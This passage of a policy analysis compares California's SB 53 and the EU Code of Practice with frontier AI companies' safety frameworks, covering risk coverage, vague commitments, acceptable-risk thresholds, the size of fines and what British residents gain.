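The clearest change is in which risks companies cover. The Code requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, covers all four. Its Preparedness Framework does not. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked there in April 2025, then restored it as harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework. If the Midas Project is right about the missing tiers, the change has so far been mostly on paper.

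Other companies made similar changes at about the same time. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out, and Meta's framework of April 2026 describes a test for loss of control. The law may have prompted these changes, but so may the growing evidence about both dangers. A stronger comparison would apply SaferAI's 65 criteria to the new versions, since SaferAI has already used them to assess frameworks from before these deadlines.

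The law has also led companies to split their policies in two. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI did much the same in May. A company can then put the commitments it is certain to keep in the legal document and its more ambitious ones in the voluntary one, where breaking them carries less legal risk. In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause unilaterally, and the law did not prevent this.

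No company has clearly published its first framework because a law required one. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had none in June 2026. Mistral signed the Code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public cannot read. Alibaba easily passes California's revenue test, but outsiders don't know whether it has trained a model above the computing threshold. The non-binding Seoul deadline led to more new public frameworks than SB 53 has, mainly because most companies covered by SB 53 already had one.

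### Does the law reward vague policies?

When a law makes a company's safety policy enforceable, the company's lawyers will want the policy to contain fewer numbers and dates. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its own deadline. Under SB 53, missing a similar deadline in the framework the law requires could be a violation. A company that had promised only to test "in a timely manner" could have finished two months later without breaking its promise. Companies can choose the vaguer wording because they write the policies themselves. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

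SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover a list of subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance, and a company that makes a significant change to its framework has to publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. But the company can still set a threshold as loose as "substantially accelerating".

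Audits won't solve the problem by themselves. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors in Illinois will check whether companies comply with "their own standards". An auditor could confirm that a company had carried out "appropriate" tests without learning whether the tests were any good. The EU Code handles this better because it calls for measurable tiers and lets officials see and question the whole framework. A state could copy that, or let a regulator send back a framework that is too vague to audit.

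### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident, a gap it shares with the companies' own policies.

Supporters of "trust but verify" can fairly reply that nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to put a limit in a statute. That argument is weaker as a reason to leave the whole judgement to the company, because officials can review a judgement without setting a number. In Europe the company also sets its own criteria, but the Commission can challenge its reasoning and restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk. California's attorney general can punish a company for breaking its framework, but SB 53 gives no power to block a release on the grounds that the framework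 accepts too much danger.

### Are the fines large enough?

California's maximum fine of $1 million equals 13 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion a year. If a two-week delay cost that developer only 1% of its sales for the period, it would lose about $15 million, so it would save money by skipping the delay and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. The European maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue, which is far more than the delay would cost.

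California's fine applies to each violation, so the fines could add up, and a finding that a company broke the law would help anyone suing it. A company may end up paying more under older laws, even though the unfair competition law that Bonta is using carries a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. But California courts can count every misleading message or misled customer separately, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

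A company may also care more about an official finding that it broke the law than about the fine, especially if it sells to banks and governments. In that case, SB 53 would mainly be a reliable way to trigger reputational pressure.

### What British residents gain

Britons benefit from these laws too. Developers generally sell the same models everywhere, so a safeguard that OpenAI adds to comply with EU or California law usually also protects British users. Anyone in Britain can read the frameworks and model reports that California requires, and British journalists and campaigners can use them to catch broken promises. SB 53's definition of catastrophe also isn't limited to deaths in California.

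Countries without their own law, such as Britain, benefit much less from other governments' laws when something goes wrong. Companies send incident reports to officials in California, the European Union and soon New York and Illinois, but have no duty to tell the British government. The European Commission can restrict a model in the EU while the developer keeps selling it in Britain. The Commission's duties concern risks to the EU, so a danger specific to Britain, such as a weakness in NHS software, might not interest its AI Office. A safety researcher in a developer's London office probably can't rely on California's whistleblower protections.

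British residents also have no vote on whether the state laws stay in force. CSIS notes that the American federal government has actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, and Congress could override the state laws with a weaker national one. Britain would then lose whatever protection the state laws had given it, without any decision by Parliament.
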